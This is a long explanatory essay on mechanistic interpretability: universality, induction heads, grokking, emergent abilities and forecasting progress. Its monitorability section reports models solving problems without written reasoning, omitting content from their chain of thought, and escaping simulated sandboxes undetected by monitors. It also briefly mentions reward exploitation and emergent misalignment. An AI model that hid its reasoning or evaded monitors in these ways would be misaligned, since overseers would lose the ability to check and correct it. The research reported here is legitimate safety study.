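Even if methods carry over, networks might become harder or easier to understand as they improve. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* describes a graph Olah liked to use to show how interpretability changes with model strength. Interpretability starts high with simple models such as linear regression, where each coefficient has a plain meaning, and falls as models become more complicated. Olah's theory was that middling models lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, so they rely on confused approximations. He thought stronger models could express the real concepts, so interpretability would rise again until about human level.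 He expected it to fall after that, because the models' concepts would still be crisp but would become alien to people.

His evidence for the rising part was that he had found the image classifier InceptionV1 easier to interpret than AlexNet, an older and weaker one. He also believed that people willing to inspect every neuron could translate a network into code they understood, even if the code was as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a large operating system. Hubinger suspected that the final fall reflected only the limits of unaided human readers. He thought interpretability might keep rising or level off if AI systems helped them.

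Later evidence complicates every part of the curve. Small models are not always easy to interpret. AlgZoo, released in January 2026, is a collection of models that had not yet been interpreted, even though each has fewer than 1,500 parameters.

Superposition could also explain the confusion in the middle. In Olah's theory, a network blurs a concept because it lacks the capacity to represent it properly. With superposition, the network may represent the concept well but store it in neurons that also respond to other things. InceptionV1 fits superposition better, because it forms a clean car detector and then spreads it over dog neurons. Larger networks have more neurons but also learn more features, so superposition gives no strong reason to expect neurons to become clearer as models grow.

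In a blind test by Elhage and colleagues, the share of interpretable neurons was about the same in the largest ordinary model as in the smaller ones, though the inspection was quick and could have missed subtler concepts. How many neurons researchers can interpret also depends heavily on their tools. Cammarata can now interpret far more of GPT-2 XL's neurons than he could in 2023, although the model has not changed. A plot of interpretability against model strength would therefore partly reflect how good the tools were at the time.

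It is harder still to test whether the strongest models use alien concepts. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 failed to capture about 39% of the variation in the model's activations. The missing part could include ideas that people have no words for, or ordinary details that the English descriptions left out. Some very small networks also do arithmetic using methods that people aren't taught in school, so unfamiliar methods are not limited to models beyond human level.

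### Do different networks learn the same things?

Olah and colleagues kept finding curve detectors, which led them to suspect that different networks learn the same features and circuits, an idea called universality. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) tested it in *A Toy Model of Universality*, using networks small enough to analyze in detail. Each network learned to combine elements of a mathematical group, which is a set with a rule for combining any two elements into an element of the same set.

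One of these groups is addition on a clock with 113 hours. The networks turn each number into an angle, add the angles, and favour the answer whose angle matches the total. On an ordinary 12-hour clock, for example, five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. If each hour is 30°, nine becomes 270° and five becomes 150°. The total is 420°, which is the same as 60°, the angle for two. A network could also use 150° for each hour. Nine would then be 270° and five would be 30°, for a total of 300°, which is the new angle for two.

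The number of degrees per hour depends on a number called the frequency, and on a 113-hour clock any frequency from 1 to 112 gives the right answer. With only one frequency, though, the right answer scores only slightly higher than the closest wrong one. If the network scores each answer by the cosine of its angle from the total, the two scores are 1 and 0.998. Networks therefore combine several frequencies whose closest wrong answers differ.

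Chughtai and colleagues trained four networks on this task from different random starting weights:

| Network | Frequencies it relied on | Variation in its output scores that these explain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16, 30, 56 | 96.9% |
| 2 | 43, 49, 52, 53 | 96.7% |
| 3 | 19, 25, 33, 56 | 95.2% |
| 4 | 11, 12, 18 | 97.9% |

All four networks solved the task almost perfectly, but only one frequency appears in more than one network. Someone who had studied network 1 would know what kind of mechanism to look for in network 4, but would find nothing at frequencies 16, 30 or 56. It is also less certain that networks share an algorithm for more complicated groups. In two networks that learned the symmetries of a 59-sided polygon, the same kind of explanation accounted for only 46% and 51% of the variation in the output scores.

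Tigges and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, found a similar pattern in language models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. One task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the name that appears only once. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* describes how complicated the circuit for this task looked when researchers first mapped it in 2022. It had more than two dozen attention heads, and the explanation did not cover the layers of neurons.

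During training, a given job could pass from some attention heads to others, but the algorithm stayed the same. The same algorithms and kinds of component could also appear in models of different sizes, and they emerged after similar amounts of training text. A researcher could therefore use a small model to estimate when a larger one would acquire a skill, which is the closest these studies come to a scaling law for mechanisms. However, the models belonged to one family and learned from the same data, which made the findings more likely to carry over between them, and even the largest model was tiny by current standards.

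Comparisons from 2025 and 2026 involve more capable models. After OpenAI found persona features behind emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, Vetter and colleagues found features with similar effects in four open-weight models. Google DeepMind's interpretability team cites a comparison of models before and after they learned to reason at length. The models differed mainly in a few behaviors, such as backtracking. The original models could already produce these behaviors if researchers made them write a word like "wait", but they were poor at timing them. Research on an original model may therefore still apply to the reasoning model built from it.

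Findings about single features seem less likely to stay true. The effects of individual features in Claude Mythos Preview often changed during its training, so a developer who relies on a feature would need to retest it after every major round of training.

### Reasoning spread over thousands of words

Chughtai's networks produce an answer in a single pass through their layers. Today's strongest models may write thousands of tokens before they answer, making a new pass for each one. Google DeepMind's team says most mechanistic interpretability methods implicitly assume a single pass and do not extend to these models.

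It is hard to trace how one step in a model's reasoning influences the next, because the model picks each token at random, weighted by probability, and researchers cannot calculate a gradient through a random draw. The same prompt can also lead to very different reasoning. Each chosen token becomes part of the input for everything that follows, so a full circuit might have to include an event such as the model writing "wait" 2,000 tokens earlier. Editing the text is risky too, because the model may then be continuing something it would never have written.

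The team supervised work that treats the sentences in a model's reasoning as the parts of its computation. To measure how much a sentence matters, researchers have the model continue 100 times from just before it and 100 times from just after it, then compare how often the final answer is right. If the model gets 45 right without the sentence and 80 right with it, the sentence raises the chance of a correct answer by about 35 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 13. Testing every sentence in a 500-sentence piece of reasoning would take about 50,000 continuations, so researchers would probably have to choose which ones to test.

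Google DeepMind's team sees a close analogy with earlier work on activations, the intermediate states between a model's input and output. The sentences a model writes between a prompt and its final answer are also intermediate states. Researchers can still change one and see what follows, but they have to work out new ways to do this.

### Reasoning that stays off the page

Studying sentences helps only if the important steps appear in them. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published a report on how overseeing AI systems was likely to become harder, then tracked the relevant properties in its tests of new models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

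One test measured how hard a maths problem a model could solve without writing any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Earlier models could solve only problems that would take about six minutes. The institute also told models to leave certain content out of their written reasoning. Recent models were better at this than older ones, but still struggled to do it consistently over tens of thousands of words.

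In another test, models tried to escape from a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but could not read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. These figures exclude runs in which the model refused to try. Claude Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all its runs. The institute tested a pre-release version without its safeguards. The monitor caught nearly every escape that needed the most complicated actions.

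In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, a study done at OpenAI, Jeffrey Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that models reason better without writing out their steps when the underlying language model has a lower loss, and that some architecture changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can make a model better at controlling what its written reasoning shows. The researchers expect reasoning to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

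Both measures are indirect. The Russian business magazine Инк notes in its account of the study that models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors in separate tests. It also reports that a small model that reasons at length is easier to monitor than a larger one that writes little, and can sometimes match its performance, but the extra computation creates an economic pressure against using it.

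draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that loss and unwritten reasoning go together, and asks every leading company to publish the relationship for its own models. This is a regularity of roughly the kind Nanda wanted. Developers can estimate a model's loss before training it, so they may also be able to estimate how much it will do without writing. But the regularity comes from tests of behaviour, and nobody had to interpret a circuit to find it. It also predicts that one of the most useful ways to understand a model will become less informative.

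Changes in architecture could break such trends and the tools that read activations. GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, which sends its activations through the same layers several times before it writes each token. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* reports that OpenAI made a change that lets models think for longer between tokens. In a looped model, the same weights may compute different things on each pass, so researchers would have to check whether a feature means the same thing on the fourth pass as on the first.

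Outside researchers have few chances to test whether findings about today's models hold for later ones. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) examines whether more loops make a model's written reasoning less useful to a monitor. Its experiments relied on Ouro, the only openly available model family its researchers knew of that reasoned well and let them vary the number of loops.

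Other designs replace much of the written chain of thought with lists of numbers that the model passes to itself. Google DeepMind's team thinks the field will probably move to such models eventually, because a list of numbers can hold far more information than a word. The team wants interpretability researchers to find a replacement for reading the chain of thought, perhaps by translating the numbers back into language. But researchers would struggle to do much useful work in advance, because the team can't tell which of today's designs resemble the ones that will matter.

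Some early evidence suggests that monitoring could still work if models reason in numbers instead of words. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, gave models of both kinds hints about the answers to questions and checked whether monitors could tell when a model had relied on one. The monitors' success depended more on the task and on how much of the model's internals they could use than on whether the model reasoned in words or numbers. But reliance on a hint is simple to detect, and a plan with many steps could be much harder to recover.

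Training may also reverse some of the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes training that substantially restored the usefulness of written reasoning in models where researchers had deliberately degraded it. The training also improved undamaged models, and made both text monitors and activation probes better at predicting their behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute sees no sign that the trends will reverse by themselves, so a reversal may depend largely on whether developers use training like this on their strongest models.

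### Should researchers aim for lasting facts or lasting methods?

Gao expects artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can, to look very different from current models, and he sees this as a reason to seek deep understanding now. If developers know why a safety measure works, he argues, it is more likely to keep working on later models, or they are at least more likely to get some warning before it fails. He thinks many of the more pragmatic methods will certainly break at some point, and that their users are just hoping they last long enough. A reader who doubted that anyone could fully understand a large model still agreed that many of the projects Gao favours are more likely to apply to very different systems.

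Google DeepMind's team starts from the same uncertainty but diversifies its work differently. It picks problems that resemble some aspect of future models, such as long reasoning, and develops methods that should be useful under several accounts of how interpretability might help. It also tests those methods on practical tasks, so it can find out quickly if they don't work. This approach relies more on methods carrying over to later models than on facts about particular networks doing so. The four clock networks give it some support, because the same analysis worked on all of them even though researchers had to find each network's frequencies separately.

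The clock networks also support Gao's view, because their shared algorithm carried over and researchers who knew it knew where to look. His stronger claim is that a probe retrained for each new model might work well for years and then miss a kind of deception absent from its training examples, and its scores might give no warning.

Chain-of-thought monitoring is a partial test of this claim. Researchers had reason to think it would work because models needed to write out their steps to solve hard problems. The same reason implied that monitoring would weaken once models could do more of the work without writing. The UK AI Security Institute warned of this in May 2026, seven months before it reported the decline. So understanding why a safety measure works helped people anticipate its failure, as Gao would expect, although some of the decline came sooner than the institute had predicted. That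 understanding was fairly rough and did not depend on reverse engineering any particular network.

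## Can interpretability predict sudden jumps in ability?

Suppose a developer tests a half-trained model and finds that it cannot break into a computer system. If abilities grow steadily, the developer can expect the model to be only slightly better a week later. But if an ability can appear within a few days of training, the test gives little reassurance about the finished model. For the same reason, a test on a small model gives little reassurance about a planned model ten times larger.

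A phase change is what researchers call a fast change in what a network computes. During a single training run, they can save many copies of the network, called checkpoints, and use them to find out when an ability appeared. Jumps between model sizes are harder to study because the models usually start from different random weights and there may be only four or five sizes to compare. With so few sizes, a gradual rise between two of them can look like a jump.

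*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) cites an example in which as little as 30% more parameters could be enough for a model to start exploiting errors in its reward. In *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*, Nanda had hoped that interpretability would give advance notice of such jumps, and thought researchers might at least detect one during training.

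### Induction heads

Language models learn early in training to exploit repetition. If a text contains the pattern A B and then A comes up again, B is a good guess for the next token. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, traced this skill to pairs of attention heads. Suppose a model splits "Dursleys" into "Durs" and "leys" and has already read the name once:

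1. A head in an early layer gives each token information about the token before it. The first "leys" now carries a record that it followed "Durs".
2. When the model reaches "Durs" again, a head in a later layer searches for an earlier token that followed "Durs". It finds "leys" and makes the model more likely to write "leys" next.

The head in the later layer is the induction head. It also works on random sequences the model has never seen, so it must be applying a rule and not just recalling familiar phrases.

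Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning, the use of earlier text to predict later text, by comparing a model's loss on the 50th and 500th tokens of a passage. In models with more than one layer, the difference grew abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed about the same. Loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives the right token, so a difference of 0.4 means that p is typically about 1.5 times as high at position 500 as at position 50. Before the jump, the ratio was below 1.16.

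Induction heads formed in the same window, and the overall loss curve had a small bump there. Such a bump is unusual because the curve averages over so many predictions that learning a skill like arithmetic would not visibly change it. The change also made some predictions worse. In the opening of a Harry Potter book, "Mrs Potter" first appears after two mentions of "Mrs Dursley", and after the jump the models wrongly predicted "Dursley" instead of "Potter".

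Two things that happen together may have a common cause, so the researchers altered the architecture. They let each head blend a token's key, which other tokens use to find it, with the key of the token before:

new kⱼ = s kⱼ + (1 − s) kⱼ₋₁

The network learns a value of s between 0 and 1. This blend does the job of the early head, so a single layer can now contain an induction head. If induction heads caused the improvement, one-layer models should now show the jump for the first time, and deeper models might show it sooner. Both things happened. The researchers also removed individual heads from small trained models and found that in-context learning depended heavily on the induction heads.

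They rated their own evidence according to the kind of model:

| Claim | Small models with only attention layers | Small ordinary models | Large models (up to 13 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

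There were only about 15 checkpoints for each large model, and no removal experiments. Some other change, such as the models first learning to combine the work of different layers, might have produced both the induction heads and other forms of in-context learning.

Later work has partly filled this gap. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes removing all induction heads from three models that were predicting artificial sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance. The model with 3 billion did much worse than before but stayed above chance, so it had some other way to do part of the task. Removing the same number of randomly chosen other heads made little difference.

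Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, analysed a modified transformer on a minimal task and found that the time until an induction head appears grows with the square of the input's length, so doubling the length would quadruple the time. Nobody has a comparable formula for when a dangerous ability will appear in a commercial model.

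### Grokking

A network sometimes learns its training examples quickly but does badly on new ones for a long time, then suddenly does well on those too. Researchers call this grokking. Nanda and colleagues studied it in a one-layer transformer that learned to add on a clock with 113 hours. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all of these right but got most of the others wrong. Its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100% only after around 10,000 epochs (complete passes through the training data).

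Like Chughtai's clock networks, this one turns each number into an angle, which it represents by a cosine and a sine. At frequency k, the number a becomes the angle wa, with w = 2πk/113, and the network combines two numbers through identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

It then scores every possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is right.

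On a 12-hour clock with 30° per hour, for instance, nine o'clock has cosine 0 and sine −1, and five hours has cosine −0.87 and sine 0.5. The formulas give the total a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of 0.87, which are the values for two o'clock. Two therefore scores 1, and three scores 0.87.

The network in the experiment added up the scores from five frequencies, which reinforced each other at the right answer and mostly cancelled elsewhere. Removing any one of the five from the output greatly increased the loss, while removing everything except those five cut it by 70%.

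Once Nanda and colleagues knew the method, they could look for it in earlier checkpoints. They defined two progress measures, quantities that change gradually while a mechanism forms. Restricted loss is the network's loss when only the five frequencies are kept in its output, so it falls as the trigonometric method starts to work. Excluded loss is the network's loss on its training examples when those frequencies are removed, so it rises as the network comes to depend on them.

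| Phase | Epochs | Inside the network | Loss on new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Excluded loss falls and restricted loss stays high | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Excluded loss rises and restricted loss starts to fall | Still high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | The memorised answers fade and restricted loss keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

The sudden success came at the end of a slow process. Training included weight decay, which shrinks the weights, and the general method needs smaller weights than a memorised table. The network therefore built the general method while it was still relying on memorised answers. Its accuracy on new pairs rose when weight decay removed those answers, which had been interfering.

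These measures would have given thousands of epochs of warning, but nobody could have calculated them during training because both require the five frequencies, which the researchers found in the finished network. Another training run would probably produce different frequencies. The researchers also tracked how concentrated the weights were in a few frequencies, without specifying which ones. That measure requires less advance knowledge, but it rose sharply only during cleanup, when the loss on new pairs was already dropping.

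Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they could not have predicted when the jump would come, and that their measures apply only to small networks on one task. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) add that nobody has shown that numerical findings about grokking carry over to large language models, which are trained on far more data with fewer passes through it.

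### Is the jump only in the measurement?

Most of the alarm about jumps came from comparing models of different sizes. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. They concluded that nobody could predict such an ability simply by extrapolating from smaller models.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argued that the scoring often creates the jump. Suppose an answer has L tokens, the model gets each right with probability p, and the test gives credit only if all of them are right. If errors are independent, the chance of success is pᴸ. For an answer of ten tokens:

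| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

The model's mistakes decrease gradually, but its test score rises suddenly. A small test makes the improvement look even more sudden. A model that solves one problem in 1,000 has about a 90% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 problems, so it may appear to lack the ability completely.

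Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on four sizes of GPT-3. The ability to add four-digit numbers seemed to appear suddenly when they required the whole answer to be right, but improved gradually when they counted the errors. With more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two of the 39 main scoring methods. One required an exact match, and the other gave all-or-nothing marks for multiple-choice questions. The researchers also created apparent jumps in image networks by choosing a strict enough scoring method.

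Sometimes, though, only complete success matters. If a cyberattack needs ten correct steps in a row, the danger can rise suddenly even when the attacker's accuracy per step improves smoothly. A developer who measures accuracy per step can anticipate that rise. If all-or-nothing scoring explained every jump, developers would mainly need better scoring, and interpretability would have little to add.

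Discontinuous scoring doesn't explain every jump. In-context learning is measured using loss, a continuous score, and it still improved abruptly when induction heads formed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) similarly reports that performance on MMLU and C-Eval, two broad tests of knowledge, began to improve once a model's loss fell below a certain threshold. This remained true when the researchers replaced accuracy with the probability of the correct answer or with the Brier score, which is a squared error.

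Comparing several training runs at each model size can also reveal jumps that an average hides. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, notes that runs of the same size may fall into two groups, one with the ability and one without. More runs may gain the ability as models grow, so the average rises smoothly despite this split. A developer about to train one very expensive model would then need to know whether that model will gain the ability.

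*The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) takes the strongest position in favour of looking inside the network. It argues that no score can settle whether a new ability has emerged, because some scores miss a real change and others jump without one, so researchers have to examine what changed in the network's representations. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) describes an easier check: looking for several continuous measures of a model's output, such as word length and vocabulary, that change abruptly at the same moment. Simultaneous changes are hard to attribute to any one score, but they don't identify the mechanism.

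Even an internal change may be less sudden than it looks. Barez and colleagues describe controlled experiments in which many attention heads gradually took on induction-like behaviour, and their combined effect produced a sharp improvement. They consider it unresolved which jumps in behaviour reflect real changes in a model's mechanisms.

### Many small jumps under a smooth curve

A language model's overall loss falls smoothly as it grows, which seems hard to square with sudden new abilities. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, show how both could be true. They suppose that a network's knowledge consists of separate skills, which they call quanta, and that a network either has a given skill or lacks it. Training teaches the most useful skills first. The skill in position k on the list helps with a fraction pₖ of predictions, and these fractions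 follow a power law:

pₖ ∝ k^(−(α+1))

If each skill reduces the loss by the same amount wherever it helps, the loss still to be removed after n skills is proportional to the sum of pₖ over all the skills not yet learned. For large n, that sum is roughly proportional to n^(−α), so the loss follows a power law too:

L(n) − L(∞) ∝ n^(−α)

With α = 1, for example, the usefulness of the skills is proportional to 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The sum of the terms after the tenth is about 1/10, and after the hundredth about 1/100. Each skill arrives all at once, but the hundredth contributes only 1/10,000, too little to notice on the loss curve. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to the size of the model, which gives the familiar scaling law.

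Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task that works this way. It had 500 subtasks, and in each one the network had to determine whether three particular digits in a string of zeros and ones contained an odd number of ones. Some subtasks came up much more often than others. The network learned each one abruptly, roughly in order of how common it was, while the average loss fell smoothly.

The evidence from real language models is much weaker. In models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, the loss on some tokens fell sharply at one size, but on most tokens it fell at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest this is because most predictions depend on many skills. They acknowledge that gradual learning might be a simpler explanation, and that some of the sharp drops may be noise because they trained only one model of each size.

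They also tried to find the skills by grouping 10,000 tokens according to which of the smallest model's weights would have to change for it to predict each token better, assuming that predictions with a shared mechanism would call for similar changes. Many groups made sense, such as one for continuing a numbered sequence. The group sizes fell with an exponent of about −1.24, while the theory predicted −1.08. The researchers put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with the theory but could also fit others.

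If the model is right, researchers could forecast an ability by estimating how often it would help predict the training text. Suppose a network must see a skill used 10,000 times to learn it. A skill that helps with one token in 100,000 would then appear after a billion tokens, and one that helps with one token in a million would appear after ten billion. But Michaud and colleagues assume that skills are independent, while a dangerous ability probably depends on many skills, some of which may build on others. Nobody has a good way to estimate how often an ability such as planning a cyberattack would help predict the training text.

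The theory also predicts that loss falls with the number of training steps as a power law with exponent α/(α + 1). *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the theory predicts the effect of model size well but usually underestimates this exponent, so real models improve faster during training than the theory implies.

### Watching a network develop

Developmental interpretability studies how structures form during training, instead of starting from the finished network. Its researchers want a measure that would reveal a change even if nobody yet understood its mechanism. Their main candidate is the local learning coefficient (LLC), which comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics.

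The LLC describes how much room a network has to change its weights without doing noticeably worse. As ε shrinks, the volume of nearby weight settings that raise the loss by less than ε shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, where λ is the LLC. If a network has one weight w and loss w², the loss stays below ε while w is within √ε of zero, so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, w can move as far as the fourth root of ε, so λ is 1/4. With ε = 0.0001, w can move 0.01 from zero in the first case and 0.1 in the second. Both networks have zero loss at w = 0, so two networks with the same loss can have different LLCs. A lower LLC means that the loss is flatter around the current weights and, in this theory, that the network is simpler.

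Researchers estimate the LLC by sampling weights around a checkpoint. Unlike restricted loss, it doesn't require a list of frequencies from the finished network. According to Barez and colleagues, the LLC's curve changes direction at about when known structures form in transformers. But a change in the LLC doesn't identify the new ability, and researchers have matched these changes to known events only after training. Nobody has yet used the LLC to predict a transition.

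Other structures do appear before the behaviour they support. Barez and colleagues cite a study of models that fill in missing words, in which attention heads that track grammar formed before scores on a grammar test improved. Suppressing those heads delayed the improvement, so they probably helped cause it. In another study, the circuits for recalling facts formed while the model's factual knowledge had stopped improving, and rapid progress followed, so someone who knew which circuits to watch would have had a warning.

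A 2026 method called POLCA looks for changes without starting from a particular circuit. It tracks the loss on individual training examples and groups the ones that improve together. This can reveal concepts that a network learned abruptly even though its overall loss curve showed no jump. POLCA finds the moment of a jump more precisely than ordinary tests do, but only after the jump has happened.

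### Explanations after the fact

Segerie argues in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* that interpretability has explained jumps in ability but not predicted them. Nanda had cited induction heads as an example of how interpretability could help people predict what models would do. Segerie replies that the loss curve and a simple copying test had shown the rapid gain, and that interpretability added only that a certain kind of attention head appeared at the same time. With grokking too, he says, researchers saw the jump first and looked inside the model afterwards. He asks whether there are any counterexamples.

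Segerie also gives a case where nobody examined the model's internals. DALL-E 2, an image generator, could not spell words correctly, but two months later another generator, Imagen, could. He thinks people who want to know what future systems will do would learn more from reading new research papers than from interpretability.

His account of the two famous cases is largely fair. Barez and colleagues support him in a survey three years later, where they find that nearly all the evidence for internal early warnings is retrospective. Researchers study the finished mechanism, use it to define a measure, and then apply that measure to old checkpoints.

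In one of a few counterexamples, Olsson and colleagues used their understanding of the mechanism to predict that one-layer models would show the jump if each head could blend neighbouring keys. They would not have thought of that experiment from a loss curve alone. But they were predicting the effect of their own change to a small model, and they did not predict when the jump would happen.

Also in 2023, Varma and colleagues made bolder predictions about grokking, which Barez and colleagues describe. They explained grokking as a competition between a circuit that memorises and one that generalises. The memorising circuit needs larger weights as the number of examples grows, while the generalising circuit needs weights of about the same size however many examples there are. So memorising should need smaller weights than generalising when the amount of data is below some critical level. They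 therefore predicted that a network that had already grokked would lose the general method if researchers went on training it with too few examples, and that a network trained on close to the critical amount might generalise only partly. Nobody had reported either effect, and experiments confirmed both. This meets Segerie's challenge, although only for small networks on artificial tasks.

The examples most relevant to safety come from fine-tuning. OpenAI's toxic persona feature gave early warning of misalignment, but the researchers had found it by studying models that were already misaligned. Persona vectors can give an even earlier warning. Barez and colleagues report that, before fine-tuning begins, researchers can compare training data with a persona vector and pick out the data that would strengthen the corresponding trait. This predicts a change from a model's internals, but only in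 a trait that researchers have already named and as a result of data they can inspect.

These successes suggest a use for interpretability that Segerie's objection does not rule out. After one model gains an ability, researchers can work out the mechanism behind it and watch for that mechanism in the next model. This would be useful if the mechanism takes a similar form in both models. It would not help with the first model to gain a dangerous ability, because there would be no finished mechanism to study. Barez and colleagues outline how a developer might set a limit on some measure in advance, monitor it during training, intervene if the model crosses the limit, and test again. They know of no published system that does all of this at scale.

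### Forecasts that do not look inside

Interpretability also has to compete with forecasts based on behaviour. One method uses fine-tuning. A small model may fail at a task that a larger one can do, but succeed after some training on it. With more training examples, smaller models succeed. Snell and colleagues (2024) measured this relationship and extrapolated it to zero examples to estimate when the ability would appear without fine-tuning. Barez and colleagues report that the method, using only small models, could predict whether an ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much compute.

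This is better evidence that abilities can be predicted than anything interpretability has produced for language models, because it predicted particular abilities in larger models without any knowledge of their mechanisms. But the method requires a test for the ability and examples to train on, so it can't predict an ability nobody has thought of. A range of four times the compute may also be too short for a company planning a much larger model.

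If an ability appears when loss falls below a known threshold, developers can also use loss to estimate in advance which model will have it. But they usually learn the threshold from the first models that have the ability, so this method also works best for abilities that have already appeared.

Some jumps occur because a company starts using the same model much more. A harmful response that occurs once in a million requests will probably not show up in a test of 1,000. Jones and colleagues (2025) found that the highest probabilities of harmful behaviour in a small sample of requests grow predictably with sample size. Barez and colleagues report that this allowed forecasts for up to 1,000 times more requests, for behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemistry.

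Broader forecasts follow trends across many tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, grades tasks by how long they take a human expert and estimates the longest task each model can complete. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that this helps because models soon reach top marks on any one test, and progress on one test is a poor guide to progress on another. Someone who followed speech recognition scores in 2013 could not have foreseen that reading comprehension would improve rapidly after 2016.

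METR originally estimated that this length doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the updated figures, puts the more recent rate at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. Such a trend can change pace, and it does not show which ability will come next.

METR looked more directly for a change in the pace of AI progress in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's researchers worked with Anthropic's data on training, compute and unreleased models from August 12 to October 29, and interviewed staff. They took Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores and compared how fast it rose before and after October 2025.

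The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but considered that share very uncertain. It gave little weight to informal polls in which staff estimated that the latest model made them about 12 times as productive.

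METR's overall estimate was that the pace on well-defined tasks had doubled, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae notes that the index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers easily checked tasks, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, said that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up could show others how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

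The acceleration surprised some of the people who study it most closely. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz recalls that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up and that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The scores of the unreleased models point to a lasting acceleration and rule out a single jump at Claude Mythos with progress otherwise at its old pace. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone could suggest such a jump.

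## Can it show whether feared forms of misalignment are real?

Faster progress is more worrying if capable models are likely to become misaligned, and informed people disagree about how likely that is. Researchers hoped that finding a feared mechanism in a model nobody had trained to have it would persuade sceptics and support caution. Evidence against a fear would be just as valuable, because people could then focus on more likely dangers. Google DeepMind's shutdown experiment on Gemini 2.5 Pro provided some evidence against one such fear, although the researchers did not need to examine the model's activations to get it.

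### From a fear to a prediction

To test a threat model by looking inside a network, researchers have to work out what they should find if the threat model is right. They also need the most plausible harmless explanation for the same behaviour, and an observation that would distinguish the two.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous in some particular way. If a certain feature is active in 90% of such models and in 80% of harmless ones, finding it raises the chance only to 11%. If it is active in just 5% of harmless models, finding it raises the chance to 67%, and failing to find it lowers the chance to about 1%. So a feature that a threat model predicts is strong evidence of danger only if harmless models rarely have it.

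| Fear | What it predicts inside the network | Harmless explanation | What could tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model searches for ways to reach an unintended goal | It represents future steps and chooses them because they lead to that goal | It follows rules of thumb, or plans how to do its assigned task | Its plans control its behaviour and keep leading to the same unintended result in new situations |
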